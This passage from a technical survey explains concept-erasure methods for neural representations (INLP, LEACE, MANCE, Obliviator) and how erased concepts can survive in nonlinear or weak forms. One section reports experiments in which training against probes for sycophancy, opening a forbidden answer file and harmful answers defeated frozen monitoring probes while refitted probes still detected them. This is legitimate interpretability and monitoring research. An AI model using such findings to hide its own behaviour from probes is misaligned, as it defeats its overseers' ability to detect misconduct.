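INLP refits the probe in every round, so it also finds redundant linear copies of the concept, but it can delete far more than the concept. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to remove 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 of the representation's 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. The paper's own method deleted 17 dimensions.

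A small example shows why INLP deletes so much. Suppose that the concept z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the representation has two coordinates:

x₁ = z + n
x₂ = n + m

Here n and m are independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. By itself, the second coordinate contains no information about z, but it shares the noise n with the first. The best linear probe computes 2x₁ − x₂, which cancels some of the noise. Its accuracy is 92.1%, compared with 84.1% for a probe that uses x₁ alone.

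INLP therefore deletes the direction (2, −1). The remaining component is proportional to x₁ + 2x₂ = z + 3n + 2m, which still contains z, so a new probe reaches 60.9%. The second round deletes this component too, which sets both coordinates to zero and destroys the whole representation, although deleting x₁ alone would have removed the concept.

This happened because the probe gave weight to a coordinate uncorrelated with the concept. A probe can also rely on features that do correlate with the concept. If most nurses in a set of biographies are women, a gender probe will use signs of the nursing profession along with direct signs of gender, and deleting the probe's direction damages both. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) warned about this problem in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Belrose and colleagues credit them with showing, in theory and in experiments,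 that INLP needlessly damages useful parts of the representation that are orthogonal to the concept.

### When every linear probe must fail

Belrose and colleagues proved exactly when linear probes can learn nothing about a concept. Let X be the representation and Z the concept's label, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ has one entry for each pair of a coordinate and a class. The entry is positive if the coordinate tends to be above its average for inputs in that class, and zero if there is no linear relationship. The theorem says that the following statements are equivalent:

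- X linearly guards Z, meaning that no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.
- Every class has the same mean representation.
- Every entry of Σ_XZ is zero.
- Every linear score has the same average in every class.

The theorem applies to convex losses, which include log-loss and squared error. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions never exceeds the average of their losses.

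The link between means and covariances follows from the definition of covariance. For coordinate i and class j,

Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) · (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i])

Every class has a positive probability, so the covariance is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean.

If all classes have the same mean and the loss is convex, no linear probe can have a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Convexity implies that a probe's average loss on the inputs of one class is at least the loss it would have if it gave them all their average score. For a linear probe, this average score is its score at the class mean. Classes with the same mean therefore have the same average score, so the probe's loss is at least that of giving every input this score.

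The converse also holds. If a constant guess minimizes the log-loss among linear probes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the probe's weights must be zero at that guess. For each class, this gradient is proportional to the difference between the mean representation of that class and the mean representation of all other inputs, so every such difference must be zero.

An affine edit r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector, changes the cross-covariance from Σ_XZ to PΣ_XZ. By the theorem, the edited representation is linearly guarded exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0. For a concept with two values, P must map the difference between the two class means to zero.

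In the example above, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ along (1, 0). INLP deleted (2, −1), the best direction for reading the concept. One round of INLP is enough for a two-valued concept only when these two directions are the same.

A simpler method, Mean Projection, deletes the difference between the class means directly. It guarantees linear guardedness in one step for any two-valued concept.

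### The LEACE eraser

Many edits satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0, including one that sets everything to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit that satisfies the condition while changing the representations as little as possible on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P_WΣ W (x − E[X])

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the representation to edit, and E[X] is the mean representation.
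- Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the representation, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.
- W = (Σ_XX^½)⁺ is the whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. The exponent ½ denotes the matrix square root.
- The superscript ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. It equals the ordinary inverse when one exists and otherwise ignores directions in which the data do not vary. W⁺ therefore reverses the whitening.
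- P_WΣ = (WΣ_XZ)(WΣ_XZ)⁺ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ. It keeps only the part of the whitened data that correlates with the concept.

From right to left, the formula centres the representation, whitens it, isolates the part that correlates with the concept and reverses the whitening. It then subtracts the result from the original representation. Belrose and colleagues proved that no affine edit that achieves linear guardedness makes a smaller mean squared change, whether the change is measured by Euclidean distance or any other distance that comes from an inner product.

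For a two-valued concept, the formula becomes simpler. Code the concept as a single number z, let σ be its covariance with the representation, and assume that Σ_XX is invertible. Then

r(x) = x − σ · [w·(x − E[X])] / (w·σ), where w = Σ_XX⁻¹σ

The vector w contains the weights of the least-squares probe for z, and σ points along the difference between the class means. LEACE uses the probe to set how much to subtract, but subtracts it along the difference between the means. INLP uses the probe's direction for both purposes, and Mean Projection uses the difference between the means for both.

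The two-coordinate example has a mean of zero and the covariances

Σ_XX = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and Σ_XZ = (1, 0)

The inverse of Σ_XX is ⅓ · [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], so w = (⅔, −⅓) and w·σ = ⅔. The amount to subtract is therefore

(⅔x₁ − ⅓x₂) / ⅔ = x₁ − x₂/2

LEACE subtracts this from the first coordinate only, which turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂/2, x₂). The mean squared change is

E[(x₁ − x₂/2)²] = 2 − 1 + ½ = 1.5

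Mean Projection sets x₁ to zero here, which gives a mean squared change of E[x₁²] = 2. LEACE makes a smaller change because it replaces x₁ with x₂/2, the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂. This estimate preserves some of the noise the two coordinates share and contains no information about z.

| Edit | Result | Mean squared change | Best linear accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 0 | 92.1% |
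| INLP, one round | (x₁ + 2x₂)/5 · (1, 2) | 1.2 | 60.9% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | 50% |
| Mean Projection | (0, x₂) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | 50% |
| Oracle LEACE | (x₁ − z, x₂) | 1 | 50% |

Oracle LEACE, in the last row, is a variant that uses the true label of every input it edits. This lets it make a smaller change, but it can't edit unlabelled inputs.

In this example, LEACE erases the concept completely, because n and m are independent of z. In general, the theorem guarantees only that the class means are equal. The classes can still differ in their spread or shape, which a nonlinear probe may detect.

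Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE by trying to remove gender from BERT representations of short biographies. They compared it with INLP and with RLACE, which searches for a projection by training it against a probe that tries to predict the concept. Only LEACE reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance with a small edit, the deletion of a single direction. It also ran about 100 times faster than RLACE.

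A transformer may need an edit at every layer, since later layers can restore a concept from other token positions. Fitting all the edits on the original network and then applying them together may not work, because each edit changes the representations that later layers receive. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit LEACE one layer at a time, starting at the first, with the edits to earlier layers already applied.

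In some models, this procedure lengthened the vectors at some layers so much that the network's output was no longer a valid number. LEACE can make a vector longer, as in the example, where it turns (0, 2) into (1, 2). Belrose and colleagues fixed this by using a weighted average of the LEACE matrix and an orthogonal projection that also satisfies PΣ_XZ = 0. Any such average satisfies the condition too, so the guarantee still holds.

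### Why the number of INLP rounds is not a concept's dimension

*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* proves that the number of rounds INLP needs to remove a concept depends on the coordinate system. If INLP needs 40 rounds, the network therefore does not necessarily spread the concept over 40 dimensions. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) used a count of this kind in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* to estimate how many dimensions a physical variable occupies.

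The proof uses two independent Gaussian variables, S and N, and a label that records whether S is positive. The representation is

X = (S + aN, N)

for some fixed number a. Changing a is an invertible operation, so it neither adds nor removes information. For every a, a single linear combination of the coordinates contains everything the representation says about the label, and a suitable edit that removes one dimension makes the representation independent of it. Yet the iterative procedure stops after one round if a = 0 and after two rounds otherwise.

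The reason is the same as in the example with shared noise. The class means differ along (1, 0), while the least-squares probe points along (1, −a). If a is not zero, deleting the probe's direction leaves part of the difference between the means.

How much remains depends on a. With a = 1, the best linear predictor after the first round can still explain about 13% of the variance in the label. This percentage approaches zero as a does, so when a is small, a practical stopping rule may end the procedure after one round anyway. The paper therefore tested a version with a realistic stopping rule on 4,000 simulated examples, with two-dimensional S and N and a concept given by an angle. All 20 runs with a = 0 stopped after one round. Runs with a = 1 averaged 5.75 rounds, even though they were capped at eight.

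The same paper reports a similar effect in a real network. The researchers took representations of photographs from V-JEPA2, a video model, and tried to delete the information about whether a hand was touching an object. After ten deletions, new probes had an average AUC of 0.665 in the original coordinates, compared with 0.776 when the researchers first stretched the representation by different amounts in different directions. Rotating the representation made no difference, because a rotation preserves all lengths and angles. Standardising the coordinates, a routine preprocessing step, may affect the result because it stretches some coordinates more than others.

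LEACE gives equivalent results in any of these coordinate systems because it accounts for the data's covariance. Stretching the representation and then applying LEACE has the same effect as applying LEACE and then stretching. But the number of directions LEACE deletes doesn't measure how widely a network spreads a concept either. That number is at most one less than the number of classes, so it is at most one for a two-valued concept, and Belrose and colleagues needed 17 directions for 18 tags.

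### New data and rounding errors

The theorem assumes that the eraser uses the true means and covariances. In practice, researchers estimate them from a sample, and linear guardedness then holds only for that sample.

A common check is to apply LEACE to a dataset and then fit a logistic probe to the same data. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this probe will have an AUC of exactly 0.5. The result follows mathematically because LEACE has equalised the class means of that sample, so the check provides no evidence about new inputs.

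*Iterative Erasure Count* measured how much signal can remain in new data after erasure. In its simulation, representations had 1,024 dimensions of independent noise, and the label depended only on the sign of the first coordinate. An eraser estimated the difference between the class means from a sample and deleted that difference. The simulation then tested whether new probes could predict the label from separate data.

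| Examples used to fit the eraser | AUC of a new probe |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 |

Deleting the true direction gave an AUC of 0.499. Small sampling errors in 1,024 coordinates add up to a large error in the estimated direction, which is typically about 76° from the true one with 100 examples and still about 24° from it with 8,000. Anyone who saw only the AUC of 0.881 might have concluded that the network had a second copy of the concept, although the simulation contained none.

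He and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for LEACE. If the original signal is strong, the squared size of the class difference that remains after whitening is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. Doubling the number of dimensions therefore requires about twice as many examples to keep the remaining difference the same.

Rounding can also leave a signal behind. Sharma and Khattar (2026), in *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, applied LEACE to 512-dimensional features from ResNet-18, an image classifier, for pairs of image categories such as cats and dogs, where guessing would be right half the time. They tested the edited features with a probe trained in small steps by gradient descent and with a ridge probe, whose weights are found directly by solving a system of equations.

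| Arithmetic and test data | Gradient-trained probe | Ridge probe |
|---|---|---|
| Single precision, fitting data | about 0.51 | 0.83–0.96 |
| Double precision, fitting data | about 0.51 | about 0.51 |
| Double precision, held-out data | not reported | 0.585–0.598 |

Single precision stores numbers with about seven significant digits and double precision with about sixteen. In single precision, LEACE did not quite remove the direction it was meant to delete. A tiny difference between the classes remained in a direction where the features otherwise barely varied. A probe needs extremely large weights to use this difference. A probe fitted by solving the equations directly found these weights, but one trained by gradient descent did not.

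Coarser 16-bit formats also brought the ridge probe back to about 0.51. Sharma and Khattar attribute this to rounding rough enough to break up the small signal. They always changed the eraser's and the probe's precision together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They recommend fitting the eraser in double precision and testing it with a ridge probe.

The held-out result of 0.585 to 0.598 is a separate problem, because more precise arithmetic can't correct estimates from a finite sample. A researcher who used only the gradient-trained probe would have missed the leak in single precision, and one who tested only on the fitting data would have missed the leak on new images.

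### What a guarded representation can still reveal

A linear rule may predict a linearly guarded concept accurately, even with perfect estimates and exact arithmetic. Suppose a single coordinate is +1 for 90% of the inputs in class A and −9 for the other 10%. For class B, it is −1 for 90% and +9 for the other 10%. Both classes have a mean of zero, so the concept is linearly guarded and LEACE would change nothing. But a rule that predicts A whenever the coordinate is positive is right 90% of the time.

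This is possible because the theorem is about convex losses, under which the rare but very large mistakes cancel the benefit of the many correct predictions. Logistic regression would give this coordinate a weight of zero and miss the rule. Representations of real inputs are rarely this lopsided, but equal means are not enough to show that no linear classifier can beat chance.

Ravfogel and colleagues therefore also define guardedness in terms of accuracy. Suppose that a concept divides the data into two equally common groups, and that no linear classifier predicts the group with an accuracy more than ε above one half. They show that for any linear yes-or-no classifier trained for another task, the share of "yes" answers then differs between the two groups by at most 2ε, or 4 percentage points if ε is 0.02.

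The protection can fail when a classifier has more than two possible answers. For example, representations might form four clusters centred at the corners of a square, with concept value A near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and value B near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both values have a mean of (0, 0), so linear probes learn nothing about the concept. But a classifier trained to predict the corner can compute a linear score for each one and choose the highest. Its answer reveals the concept value because each corner contains only one value.

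The four scores are linearly guarded because they are linear functions of the representation. Choosing the largest is the nonlinear step that makes the concept available. With only two answers, choosing the larger score means checking whether the difference between the scores is positive, which a linear probe could also do. Under a simplifying assumption about the classifier's output probabilities, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a classifier with two answers cannot leak more than the guard allows.

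A language model's final step is to choose among many thousands of tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that earlier researchers overlooked this step when they argued that the last layer could not recover an erased concept because the layer is linear.

They tested the problem on BERT representations of biographies after using RLACE to remove gender. They trained classifiers to assign each biography one of several arbitrary labels, chosen to reveal as much as possible about gender. Classifiers with four to eight labels recovered almost all of the gender information, which shows how much a classifier could leak if it were designed to do so. In tests with two labels, classifiers trained in the ordinary way to predict professions leaked much less than classifiers trained to reveal gender.

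A concept can also remain readable within groups after an eraser has removed it from the population as a whole. He and colleagues consider a hospital that wants to share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), without revealing which patients have a chest tube. In a dataset of 19,237 X-rays, pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one.

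Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax is on average one point higher when the condition is present, whether or not there is a tube. If the tube had no effect of its own, the average score would be 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without one. Linear guardedness doesn't allow this 0.77 difference. The only way to remove it while keeping the one-point effect of pneumothorax is to lower the score by 0.77 whenever there is a tube. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then use the score to infer whether the patient has a tube.

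The adjustment also makes the score worse at its intended task. An X-ray with both a pneumothorax and a tube now scores only 0.23 points higher, on average, than one with neither.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable whenever the concept and the task are associated. If a representation is linearly guarded overall and contains a linear signal for the task, it must leak the concept within at least one task class. A stronger eraser would not help, because even a representation that is fully independent of the concept must depend on it within task classes if it contains any information about the task.

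The leak can also occur without any association. LEACE removes only one direction for a two-valued concept, but the concept may correlate with different directions in different task classes. Removing the direction that correlates with the concept across the whole population can then leave a signal in at least one class.

In experiments with four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, He and colleagues found that leakage within task classes persisted in every model after LEACE. Results for the whole population differed more from those within classes when the two attributes were more strongly associated. On the X-rays, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis after erasure. The results for all patients could look like successful erasure, because an attacker who saw only the edited representations did worse at detecting tubes than someone who guessed from the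 diagnosis alone.

Belrose and colleagues found a related effect in their biography experiment, which measured how much more often a classifier recognised the correct profession for one gender than for the other. This gap would be zero if, among people in the same profession, the classifier's answers contained no information about gender. LEACE reduced the average gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier on the edited representations raised it to 0.158.

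He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the means within each task class instead. The score for pneumothorax no longer has to compensate for the tube, and linear classifiers recovered most of the performance they had lost. Leakage within diagnoses stayed within a preset margin of the level under ordinary LEACE. The new version deliberately gives up guardedness for the population as a whole, so the representations still reveal as much about tubes as the diagnosis does. This is acceptable for the hospital because it intends to share the diagnosis, but not for someone who wants to prevent any inference about the concept.

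## Can a concept survive where no linear probe reads it?

A network can store a concept in how two coordinates vary together, which linear probes cannot read and linear erasers do not remove. Researchers have found such information in image and language models after linear erasure. Nonlinear erasers remove more of it, but nobody can test every possible probe, so any claim that erasure succeeded depends on which probes the claim covers.

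### A concept stored in a product

Let s and z be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let z be the concept. The representation is

h = (s, s·z)

The first coordinate, s, is independent of z. The second, s·z, is also independent of z, because it is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever z is. But their product is s·s·z = z, so the two coordinates together determine the concept exactly.

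The four possible vectors are the corners of the square described earlier, with z = +1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and z = −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two classes have the same mean, so the representation is linearly guarded. Every linear score is also spread symmetrically around zero in both classes, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. Accuracy can still exceed chance, because the rule "predict +1 if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1" is right at three of the four corners (75%), although logistic regression would not find it.

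The classes differ in their covariance matrices:

Σ₊ = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and Σ₋ = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

The coordinates always agree in one class and always disagree in the other. LEACE removes only covariance between the coordinates and the label, which is zero here, so it returns h unchanged. A quadratic probe can use products of coordinates, so it classifies every input correctly.

A network can decode this representation with very little computation, because

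z = ½(|h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂|)

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, so four in the next layer are enough to make the product readable by a linear probe again.

Linear erasure can also create this code from an ordinary layer. Suppose that a layer has four units that compute ReLU(s + z), ReLU(s − z), ReLU(−s + z) and ReLU(−s − z). The first equals

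ReLU(s + z) = ½(1 + s + z + s·z)

and the others contain the same terms with different signs. Before the edit, a linear probe can read z from these units. LEACE removes the z terms and leaves s and s·z, which is exactly the code above.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) derive a more general version in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire. If a ReLU unit receives a + b, where b is the concept and a is another feature, removing the linear part of b leaves a term proportional to ab / max(|a|, |b|), which has the same sign as ab. In their small test network, a nonlinear probe could read the concept almost perfectly after the first linear erasure, before the network could adapt.

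### Drift, loss and nonlinear encoding

Fel and colleagues penalized models during training for using or expressing a concept, then tested whether probes could still read it. In one experiment, they trained the image model DINOv2 to tell land birds from water birds. In the training photographs, land birds always appeared on land backgrounds and water birds on water backgrounds, and the penalty discouraged the model from using the direction that separated the two backgrounds. They found three ways the original direction could stop detecting the background.

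When the penalty stayed on the original direction, the model began to represent the background along other directions, where the penalty had no effect. A linear probe can track this change if it is refitted.

Information about the background could also disappear from the layer, as it did when the researchers recalculated the direction every 100 training steps and penalized the output's sensitivity to the direction multiplied by the representation's component along it. The model could reduce this penalty by shrinking the component, and the averages for land and water merged. A refitted nonlinear probe also failed at the last layer, which is stronger evidence of removal because a product code could also produce equal averages.

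The background could also remain in a nonlinear form. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at the ninth block of the network during training. At that block, the frozen linear probe had an AUC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe had 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. The classes had nearly equal means but differently oriented covariances, as in the example with two signs. Within two layers, linear probes could decode the background again.

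To separate these cases, Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring by how much of the original linear probe may change.

| Level | Direction | Type of probe | Layer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: reused linear probe | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| L2: refitted linear probe | May change | Same | Same | Same |
| L3: refitted nonlinear probe | May change | May change | Same | Same |
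| L4: different layer | May change | May change | May change | Same |
| L5: different model | May change | May change | May change | May change |

L1 is the frozen linear probe and L2 is the refitted one. If both fail but L3 succeeds, the concept is in a nonlinear form. If only L4 succeeds, the result is harder to interpret, because the later layer may have decoded the concept from the edited layer or copied it from another token position. L5 uses a separate model to read the input or output, so its success does not show that the original model represents the concept.

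In most settings, refitted linear probes recovered the concept, so L2 was enough. The table gives three examples from language models. In the last two, the training objective included the probe's score, so training could change the activations directly to lower that score.

| Concept and model | Measure | Frozen probe before | Frozen probe after | Refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, OLMo 3 7B | AUC | 0.981 | 0.931 | 1.0 |
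| Opening a forbidden answer file, Qwen3.5-9B | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | AUC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

In a longer run on harmful answers with Mistral, the AUC of the frozen probe fell to 0.30, so it ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not. Refitted linear probes still had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.87. Nonlinear probes had AUCs only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, and the gap was about the same in a control run without a penalty for harmfulness. The training had therefore changed the linear encoding, with little sign of a move to a nonlinear one. These results come from a single random seed.

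The LEACE result probably differs because LEACE leaves nothing that a linear probe can use. Fel and colleagues studied this in a small network that kept training while they repeatedly found and deleted the concept's linear direction. They measured R², the share of the concept's variance that a probe could predict.

When deletions were 20 or more training steps apart, the network had time to rebuild a linear encoding, and linear probes reached an R² of 0.90 to 0.93. When they were 10 or fewer steps apart, linear probes reached at most 0.014, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.99. The network was still using the concept, since its accuracy after another linear erasure was 0.80 and a model without access to the concept could reach at most 0.652.

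The linear encoding regrew faster, but each deletion removed it and left the slow-growing nonlinear encoding intact. Frequent linear erasure during training may therefore produce representations that make a refitted linear probe misleading. This experiment also used a single seed and a very small network.

### A signal too weak for a linear probe

A linear probe can also fail because a concept's signal has become small compared with everything else in the representation. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input had 16 features. Each was present with probability 0.1, with a size between 0.2 and 1, and was otherwise zero. The encoder compressed them into four numbers:

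h = Ex

output = ReLU(Uh + b)

Each column of the encoder matrix E is the vector that one feature adds to h. In the main experiments, features A and B had columns pointing in opposite directions, so a linear edit that deleted B's direction also deleted A's.

Samanta and colleagues first kept the encoder fixed and trained the rest of the network to stop reporting B. They measured detection by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC), counting tied scores as half.

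After suppression, B's output had an average AUROC of 0.505 over 100 networks. Restoring one number, the output's bias, to its pre-suppression value raised the average to 0.815. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1.09% of inputs without B, the restored output detected 35.5% of inputs with B.

The bias works because ReLU turns every negative value into zero. Suppression had pushed B's score below zero for almost every input, so those outputs were all zero. A higher bias lifted some scores above zero and revealed their order, which the bias could not have created.

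A larger output is not enough to show recovery. When Samanta and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, B's output rose, but its AUROC was only 0.159 because inputs containing A alone produced larger outputs than inputs containing B alone. A small output can also be misleading. In networks with a smoother output function, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but its AUROC was still 0.851.

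Because the encoder was fixed, the representation could not change, so these results show only that the output was a poor guide to it. Samanta and colleagues then let the encoder train, in groups of 30 networks. They tested the representation with linear probes and with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees that split the data at thresholds. They also repeated the tree test after adding random noise equal to 10% of the representation's typical size before suppression.

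| What trained | Length of B's column | Linear probe, AUROC | Trees, AUROC | Trees with noise, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only, encoder fixed | 0.200 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Whole network, suppressing B | 0.0023 | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |
| Encoder and the other 15 outputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| The same, with B set to zero in training | 0.200 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
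| Encoder and B's output only | 0.176 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

When the encoder could change, training only the other outputs weakened B almost as much as suppressing B directly. The features share four dimensions, so B disturbs the reconstruction of the others, and because B is independent of them it never helps. Samanta and colleagues prove that, with the rest of the network held fixed, B adds an error of

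(σ²/n) · vᵀHv

to the other outputs. Here v is B's column, σ² is the variance of B's size, n is the number of features and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to changes in h. Shrinking v reduces this error.

Unlike the product code, the signal behind the trees' score of 0.72 vanishes under modest noise. Much of that score probably comes from the sparse inputs. None of the other 15 features is present in about 21% of inputs (0.9¹⁵). The representation is then exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it, and trees can separate these two cases with a few thresholds. A probe that separated them perfectly, but guessed whenever another feature was present, would have an AUROC of about 0.69. Such exact zeros would be rare in a language model, where many features are active at once, so a probe might not be able to read this signal there.

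The row in which B was set to zero during training shows the opposite problem. The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.702 even though B's column did not change, presumably because the other features had shifted in a way that interfered with reading B. The trees' score barely changed, so a researcher who used only linear probes would have inferred a loss of information when almost none was lost.

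Samanta and colleagues caution that their network is small, that they knew its features in advance, and that restoring the bias requires a copy from before suppression. Their results show how a hidden signal can arise but not how often it does in language models.

### Erasers that target nonlinear information

Kernel methods extend linear erasure by first mapping each representation to a longer list of features, such as all products of two coordinates. For h = (s, s·z), the list is (h₁, h₂, h₁h₂), and linear erasure deletes the third entry. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) points out that this protects only against probes that are linear in the chosen features, so a probe that applies a further nonlinear function to them may still succeed.

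Adding one more independent sign, t, to the earlier example shows why:

h = (s, t, s·t·z)

The product of these three coordinates is z, but any two of them are jointly independent of z, so both classes have the same means and covariances. An eraser that uses only single coordinates and products of two would therefore remove nothing, and a quadratic probe would not detect z afterward. Adding more sign coordinates can hide z from cubic probes too, and from probes of still higher degree. Protection against one nonlinear probe therefore may not carry over to another.

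*MANCE* uses nonlinear probes, rather than a fixed list of features, to determine what to remove. It trains a small neural network to predict the concept and calculates how each representation would have to move to change the prediction. It then moves each representation a small step, using only directions in which similar natural representations vary. This restriction is meant to protect other information. It repeats the calculation and the step, retraining the probe every eight rounds. A variant called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and an edit that removes the largest differences between the class covariances.

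The paper tested these methods on sycophancy, gender and safety in 13 language models, making 39 settings. The table shows leakage, which is how many percentage points more accurate a new nonlinear probe is than always guessing the most common class. Each eraser was allowed to reduce accuracy on another concept, such as profession, by at most five points.

| Eraser | Average leakage | Settings within the limit |
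|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 |
| LEACE and covariance edit | 8.9 | 38 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 38 |

The covariance edit removes little more than two dimensions' worth of information, yet it cut the leakage that remained after LEACE by about half. This suggests that real language models hold a good deal of concept information in the form the two-sign example describes. The zero for MANCE++ is less conclusive, because MANCE trains against small neural networks and the final test also used one, so the test does not show how a very different probe would perform. The paper describes its results as measurements with one fixed type of probe, not as guarantees.

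Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, aims to make a representation fully independent of a concept. It trains a series of encoders to reduce the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) while keeping the representation related to the original. HSIC measures how strongly smooth functions of the representation covary with functions of the concept. For a suitable choice of functions, it is zero exactly when the representation and the concept are independent. However, researchers can only estimate HSIC from a sample, and training may not reduce it to zero.

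Akbari and colleagues tested each eraser with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the most accurate. On representations from BERT, that classifier's accuracy was close to chance after Obliviator, but 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier method, depending on the dataset and on whether BERT had received further training. Some of the earlier methods had trained against nonlinear probes. *MANCE* notes that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from the original. If it does, it cannot simply be put back into the model.

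The comparison between the two methods is uncertain because *MANCE* gives two different results for Obliviator at the five-point limit. In one, Obliviator has an average leakage of 4.0 over all 39 settings. In the other, it stayed within the limit in only 13 settings and had no leakage in those.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to edit a representation and a decoder to reconstruct the original from the edited version and the true concept label. Because the decoder is given the label, the edited representation doesn't need to contain the concept, but it must keep everything else needed for reconstruction. A penalty based on HSIC pushes the edited representation towards independence from the concept.

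If reconstruction is perfect and independence is exact, the edited representation provably contains no information about the concept and as much other information as possible. The theorem does not show that training reaches this ideal, and it assumes that everything worth preserving is independent of the concept.

In a dataset of short biographies, the goal is to remove gender while preserving profession. Simai and colleagues report the following accuracies. In the BERT experiment, guessing gender would be right about 56% of the time.

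| Representations from | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, encoder and decoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The encoder and decoder kept more information about profession in every model. The Llama result is a case of partial erasure, since 63% is clearly above chance.

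Akbari and colleagues found that when Obliviator could use profession labels while erasing gender, it lost less profession accuracy on DeepSeek representations than on BERT's. They conclude that much of the loss comes from how a particular model represents profession and gender. This is plausible, but some loss is unavoidable in these data because profession correlates with gender. A representation that is fully independent of gender must lose some information about profession, however good the eraser is.

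### Which probes should count?

Akbari et al. and Simai et al. treat statistical independence as the goal. Its main advantage is that nobody has to predict who will try to recover the concept or how. Once the representations at all token positions are jointly independent of the concept, no later processing of them can recover it. Independence is therefore the right goal for a company that shares representations with strangers.

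Full independence is less useful as a test of whether an edit worked. A language model's vectors almost always determine the text, so almost any edit that keeps distinct vectors distinct would fail. The test cannot distinguish a concept that the next layer can decode from one that is very hard to decode.

Experiments also cannot test independence without assumptions about the probe. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that, with a finite sample, a complicated enough function can seem to relate the representation to the concept even when the two are independent. They therefore limit HSIC to smooth functions. In practice, this is like choosing a class of probes, because the test could miss a very irregular encoding. So researchers who demand full independence end up running tests similar to those used by researchers who define information relative to a reader.

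The alternative is to ask what the network itself could compute from the representation. Fel and colleagues removed the block above the edit in their small test network, leaving only a linear output. A nonlinear probe still read the concept with an R² of 0.93, but the network's accuracy fell to 0.50 because the linear output could not decode the product. With the block in place, accuracy stayed high. The representation contained much the same information in both cases, so whether the network could use it depended only on the layers above the edit.

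By this standard, a linear probe is too weak a test for almost any edit inside a network. Four ReLU units can decode a product, and most edits are followed by several nonlinear layers. Even the output layer of a language model, which chooses the highest of many scores, does more than a linear probe. A reasonable minimum is a probe at least as expressive as the layers after the edit. Fel and colleagues apply this reasoning to DINOv2, where their nonlinear probe failed at the last layer. They interpret the failure as erasure because the probe had more capacity than the part of the network that followed.

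A network's capabilities can change with further training. When Fel and colleagues kept training their test network between erasures, the block above the edit learned to read a code that it had not used before. A claim about a fixed model can reasonably consider only its present layers. If the developer plans to train the model further, or to release the weights to people who might, the relevant probes also include any decoder that the training could produce.

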